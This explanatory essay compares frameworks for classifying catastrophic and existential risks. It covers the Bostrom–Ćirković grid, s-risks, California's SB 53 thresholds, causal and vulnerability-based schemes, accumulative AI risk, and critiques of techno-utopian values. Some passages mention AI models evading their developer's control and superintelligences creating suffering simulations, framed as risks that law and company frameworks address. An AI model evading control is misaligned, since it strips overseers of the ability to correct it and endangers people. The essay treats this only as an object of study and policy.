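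Bostrom and Ćirković had labelled this region "hellish" and "cosmic" in their figure, but Daniel's immediate source was a later version. In the transcript, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, Daniel mentions reproducing one of Bostrom's central figures and uses the terms "pan-generational" and "crushing", which date from 2013. The talk doesn't show that Daniel took the idea of a column for outcomes worse than death from the 2008 grid.

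The meaning of "cosmic" also changed. The cosmic disaster described in the 2008 framework would leave the reachable universe without intelligent life, whereas Daniel's would fill it with beings who suffer. The 2008 definition of scope can cover Daniel's case because it counts all beings that matter morally. Daniel takes a similarly wide view, using battery hens as an example of lives so bad that it would be better not to create them.

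Daniel's argument about AI concerns artificial sentience, the possibility that computer programs could have experiences and suffer. People might create many such minds without noticing their suffering, because the minds could not communicate it. A superintelligence with an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips, might run simulations containing sentient beings to help it reach that goal. Competing agents might also cause suffering as a tactic, as countries do in war. None of these cases requires anyone to want suffering for its own sake. Daniel concludes that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, though this depends on artificial sentience being possible and arriving together with very powerful AI.

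For Daniel, whether s-risks should come first depends on their probability, how hard they are to prevent and how much work others are already doing, as well as their place at the far corner of the grid. Daniel also concedes in a later revision of the talk that some s-risks may not be existential risks. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and the rest full of happiness, some people would say that humanity had reached its potential. Existential risks are defined by how far the future falls short of what it could have been, so a future with great suffering can fall outside the definition if it contains enough good.

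### Catastrophe in law and company policy

California uses the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.

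The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evade the control of its developer or user.

These are the main definitions side by side:

| Source | What counts as catastrophic |
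|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage counts; 10,000 deaths or $10 billion does not; the range between is open |
| Koessler and Schuett | widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order |
| Grey and Segerie | about 10% of the world's population affected, over a wide area |
| SB 53 | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident of a listed kind |

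Suppose someone uses expert advice from a frontier model to make a chemical weapon and releases it in a railway station, killing 60 people and doing $200 million of damage. If the model materially contributed and the advice was not already public in much the same form, the incident exceeds California's threshold. The developer would have to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In the framework's grid, the attack would be local and terminal. It would fall far short of a global catastrophe under the 2008 definition, because it would take 167 such attacks to reach even the lower marker of 10,000 deaths.

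The law also uses a different ratio of money to lives. The 2008 markers equate one death with $1 million of damage, while California's figures equate each person killed or seriously injured with $20 million. An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, had a threshold of 100 people and the same $1 billion, or $10 million per person. As with the 2008 figures, the ratio is probably a by-product of choosing round numbers.

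A low threshold makes sense for the law because California wanted developers to disclose dangers and report accidents, whereas Bostrom and Ćirković were choosing subjects for a book. An attack that kills 60 people may reveal a capability that could kill many more. The act's findings refer to a state working group and a report on frontier AI policy, and its definition does not mention global scale, civilization or future generations. Nothing in the text suggests that the act shares more with the 2008 framework than the word "catastrophic".

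AI companies add another kind of threshold, based on a model's capabilities. The California act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Chin notes that frameworks and related documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft generally include assessments of capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. These roughly match the three kinds of conduct in the act.

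A company can test a model for such capabilities before anyone has been hurt, but it cannot predict a death toll from the test alone, because the toll also depends on who uses the model and what defences they meet. Chin connects capabilities to harm by tracing each risk from a hazard to an event and then to its consequences. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The grid describes only the consequence, while most of what a developer can control comes earlier.

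## Does sorting risks by outcome leave out what matters?

The difference between a risk's consequences and its causes also matters outside AI companies. A large asteroid, an engineered pandemic and a hostile superintelligence could all cause human extinction, so they all belong in the top right cell of the grid. But they would take very different kinds of work to prevent, and a risk's place in the grid doesn't show which kind it needs.

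In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) broadly accept Bostrom's account of which outcomes to avoid, but find that his 2013 version of the framework gives little guidance on how the risks in its worst cell differ from one another. They concede in a note that Bostrom only meant to separate existential risks from the much larger range of misfortunes.

### How a disaster becomes global

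In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) ask which critical system fails, how the failure spreads and why nobody stops it. A critical system is any system whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples range from the organs of the body to the food supply and health care. A failure in one region becomes global only if something spreads it, such as winds, air travel, or a self-copying virus or computer worm. Prevention can fail at any level, from one person's misjudgement to weak international enforcement.

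In their example of an asteroid impact, prevention fails because people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid. The impact spreads dust around the world, which blocks sunlight for so long that the food system breaks down and people cannot make up the loss. On this account, people could intervene at two points, by developing a way to deflect asteroids or by learning to produce food without sunlight.

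Bostrom and Ćirković noticed that super-eruptions and nuclear war would threaten harvests in the same way. Avin and colleagues turn that observation into a method. They plot eight disaster scenarios in a table of critical systems and ways of spreading, then plot six remedies in a table of the same form. Food production without photosynthesis stands out because it would help after an impact, an eruption or a nuclear war. They add that a remedy's priority also depends on probability, cost and effectiveness, not just on whether it helps against several risks.

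Asking why prevention failed also distinguishes disasters that look identical in the grid. A pandemic might start because governments spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, or because a laboratory accidentally released a pathogen. The death toll could be the same, but only the laboratory accident calls for better laboratory staffing and oversight. Avin and colleagues left these failures out of their tables because including them would split each scenario into many finer ones, so the part of their scheme that bears most directly on policy is the least developed.

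### Weak societies and small shocks

Liu and colleagues borrow a way of dividing up risk from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the point of contact between the two. An earthquake is a hazard, flimsy buildings are a vulnerability, and their location in an earthquake zone is an exposure. The formula is only meant to show that all three matter, and Liu and colleagues say it is not mathematically valid.

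They also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come with being human, such as the need for a constant supply of food and air. Others come from a failure to act, such as the lack of an asteroid defence, or from careless design, such as electricity grids so centralized that a solar flare could disable them. A few are deliberate. Governments keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack to deter their enemies, even though this makes an accidental war more likely.

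Liu and colleagues' boldest claim is that humanity could be ruined without any spectacular hazard. In a fragile enough society, a minor shock could set off a chain of failures, which they call a "boring apocalypse". They rely on histories of past civilizations, some of which seemed stable for a long time and then fell quickly. These histories are weak evidence about extinction, because humanity outlived all of those collapses. Liu and colleagues reply that formerly separate civilizations have merged, so a collapse might no longer stay local. That is a reason for concern, but they do not estimate how likely such a collapse is.

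The 2008 introduction is less open to this objection than its diagram. Bostrom and Ćirković stress the harm done by social breakdown. They also describe a vulnerability, though not by that name, when they report Bryan Caplan's argument, from the chapter on totalitarianism, that a totalitarian government can make other risks worse. Its subjects are afraid to publish bad news, so its leaders may overlook a looming danger.

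Outcomes also matter more to the choice of remedy than the objection implies. According to the introduction, an asteroid one or two kilometres wide could disrupt civilization, while one ten kilometres wide would have a good chance of wiping out humanity. Avin and colleagues' three questions would have much the same answers for both asteroids. But emergency food might keep many people alive after the smaller impact, while deflection could be the only adequate defence against the larger one.

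Robin Hanson's proposal for a refuge, perhaps in a deep mine, depends on the same distinction. The refuge would shelter just enough people to repopulate the world, so it would do little to lower a catastrophe's death toll but might prevent extinction. A planner can therefore use the grid to judge how bad a disaster would be and the other schemes to decide where to interrupt it.

### Does AI have to be decisive?

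Superintelligence seems to be a case where only the hazard matters. Bostrom and Ćirković write that it may leave humanity "either completely safe or altogether doomed", though they are describing superintelligence as Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines it in his chapter, not AI in general.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts sudden, "decisive" disasters with "accumulative" ones, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up and interact. These harms wear down society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In a related argument, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen propose in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that AI far short of superintelligence could act as a risk factor, making existential disasters from other sources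 more likely.

Liu and colleagues give examples of how this might happen. AI surveillance could help catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents. It could make nuclear deterrence less stable if it revealed the location of nuclear weapons that had been safe from attack. Unemployment and computer-generated propaganda could damage trust so badly that governments struggle to cooperate against any global risk.

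Some invented figures show how such effects could combine. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major nuclear war this century, and a 5% chance that humanity would never recover from one. Now suppose that AI surveillance raises the chance of war to 12%, and that the loss of trust raises the chance of no recovery to 10%:

without AI: 10% × 5% = 0.5%

with AI: 12% × 10% = 1.2%

The existential risk has more than doubled, although no AI system has attacked anyone. A list of risks by direct cause would put the whole 1.2% under nuclear war. A collapse without recovery belongs in the top right cell of the grid, however slowly it happens, but the grid cannot show how AI contributed.

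Neither kind of AI risk rules out the other. The case for accumulative risk rests mainly on plausible causal chains, and nobody has measured how much AI adds to the chance of a permanent collapse. But it shows that "safe or doomed" is a poor guide to AI policy as a whole. If AI can weaken society gradually, measures that strengthen society, such as protecting elections and power grids, also reduce existential risk, though they would do little against the superintelligence in Yudkowsky's chapter.

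### Whose idea of a good future?

The top right cell includes extinction as well as futures that people survive but that fall far short of what was possible. Deciding which futures qualify requires a view about how good the future could have been, and critics argue that the field took that view from a small group.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call this group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach". They trace it to Bostrom's papers of 2002, 2003 and 2013 and identify three beliefs behind it. Transhumanism is the view that using technology to go beyond human biology is valuable. Under total utilitarianism, the goal is the greatest possible sum of well-being, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is expected to be best for the very long run.

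Cremer and Kemp's main example concerns technological maturity, which in Bostrom's 2013 paper is roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach it as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of sustainable and fair living without major technological progress would then count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. They expect many people to find it strange to equate the two.

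Cremer and Kemp are probably right, though their evidence about public opinion is thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men. Neither survey covers the general public, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked.

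A history of the field supports the link to transhumanism. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the field's beginning to Bostrom's 2002 paper and describe a first wave of research with transhumanist and utilitarian aims. The 2002 paper divides existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into something posthuman. Somebody who sees no special value in a posthuman future would have little reason to class a crunch with extinction. (Torres, a co-author of this history, also wrote the earlier objections to the grid's axes.)

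Beard and Torres describe two later waves of research. One grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and shares its concern with the long-term future. The other studies vulnerable systems, draws on a wider range of ethical views and is less interested in ethics overall. Beard and Torres regard the waves as complementary, and many researchers have worked in more than one.

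### Can a definition avoid the problem?

Counting only extinction would avoid a dispute over ideal futures, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that even this definition needs qualifying. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. If humans evolved into another intelligent and sentient species, that need not be a disaster, so the definition should refer to intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. Even with these changes, it leaves out a permanent world tyranny and a collapse without recovery, which analysts fear for similar reasons.

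The obvious remedy is to include anything about as bad as premature extinction, but Greaves points out that people disagree about how bad extinction would be. If the value of the future is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, extinction would probably be an enormous loss. This is less clear on views that give weight only to effects on particular people, or that put preventing suffering far ahead of creating happiness. Some people even think extinction would be good because of the harm humans do to other animals.

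Timing is also a problem if an existential catastrophe is defined as an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value. If a dictator used AI to seize the world, nobody could be sure that this was an existential catastrophe until it was clear whether the regime would last. Helping someone across a road might also count if it set off a chain of events that led to tyranny a century later. Greaves therefore leans towards a definition based on the loss of expected value, which depends on what people could reasonably foresee.

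Cremer and Kemp instead conclude from this uncertainty that the line between catastrophic and existential risks is "hazy and arbitrary", because nobody understands society well enough to say which disasters would permanently change its course. They would rather study the causes of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of what humanity should become. This would make disagreements easier to see but would not remove values from the subject. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, and that nobody can call a future dystopian without saying what is bad about it.

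The charge of techno-utopianism fits Bostrom's own papers better than the 2008 introduction, where Bostrom and Ćirković treat how much worse an existential catastrophe would be as a controversial question of value. Suppose one disaster kills 99% of the world's 8 billion people and the survivors recover, while another kills everyone. The second disaster is worse by 80 million deaths if we count only people now alive, but it could be worse by trillions if we count everyone who might ever live. Bostrom and Ćirković do not require readers to choose between these answers, and they warn in a footnote that theories that add up everyone's welfare face a serious problem if the universe is infinite.

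Although the introduction does not mention technological maturity, it is still not neutral, because its definition of existential risk compares people's quality of life with what "would otherwise have been possible". If a posthuman life would be vastly better than any human one, a comfortable future without posthumans might still fall within the definition. The editors' broader category, global catastrophic risk, largely avoids this problem. It depends only on whether a disaster would seriously damage human well-being, and people with very different hopes for the future can agree that a pandemic or a famine would.

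### Do future disasters crowd out present ones?

Bostrom and Ćirković warned against letting possible catastrophes draw attention away from actual ones, and wrote that a wise person does not install a burglar alarm while the house is on fire. According to their summary of the biotechnology chapter, naturally occurring diseases in the years before the book appeared killed between a million and ten million times as many people as bioweapons programmes, biological terrorism and laboratory accidents combined. The editors still thought the man-made threats deserved study because the technology was advancing quickly.

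Critics find Bostrom's own work less restrained. In the 2013 paper, he argues that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives. Cremer and Kemp object that this reasoning downgrades every lesser catastrophe, and quote Bostrom's warning against "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Anyone who fully accepted the argument would have little reason to spend money on fighting malaria unless doing so also made humanity's long-term survival more likely.

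In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

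This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about money and political time, because someone answering a survey can worry about both extinction and biased hiring, while a legislature or charity has to divide a limited budget. Years of news coverage may also affect people differently than a few headlines do.

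The history of the field is more relevant to budgets, but it is ambiguous. According to Beard and Torres, effective altruists at first concentrated on global poverty, and some later turned to the far future because most people who will ever live may live then. The movement brought in money that helped found several research centres. Many effective altruists put AI safety ahead of nuclear security and climate change, partly because fewer people were working on it. These choices show that researchers and donors rank risks against one another, but not how much of the money would otherwise have gone to people in need today.

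Fear of extinction can also do harm in the present if governments use it to justify emergency powers. Cremer and Kemp point to the nuclear age, when the threat of sudden war helped to justify giving the American president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study that found higher death tolls from natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. This does not show that the provisions caused the extra deaths, since governments may also use more of them when a response is already going badly.

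How much present and future needs compete depends partly on the remedy. An asteroid deflection system helps no one until an asteroid threatens Earth, but disease surveillance saves lives in ordinary years and could also stop a much worse pandemic early. Liu and colleagues expect many measures that reduce vulnerability to have wider benefits of this kind.
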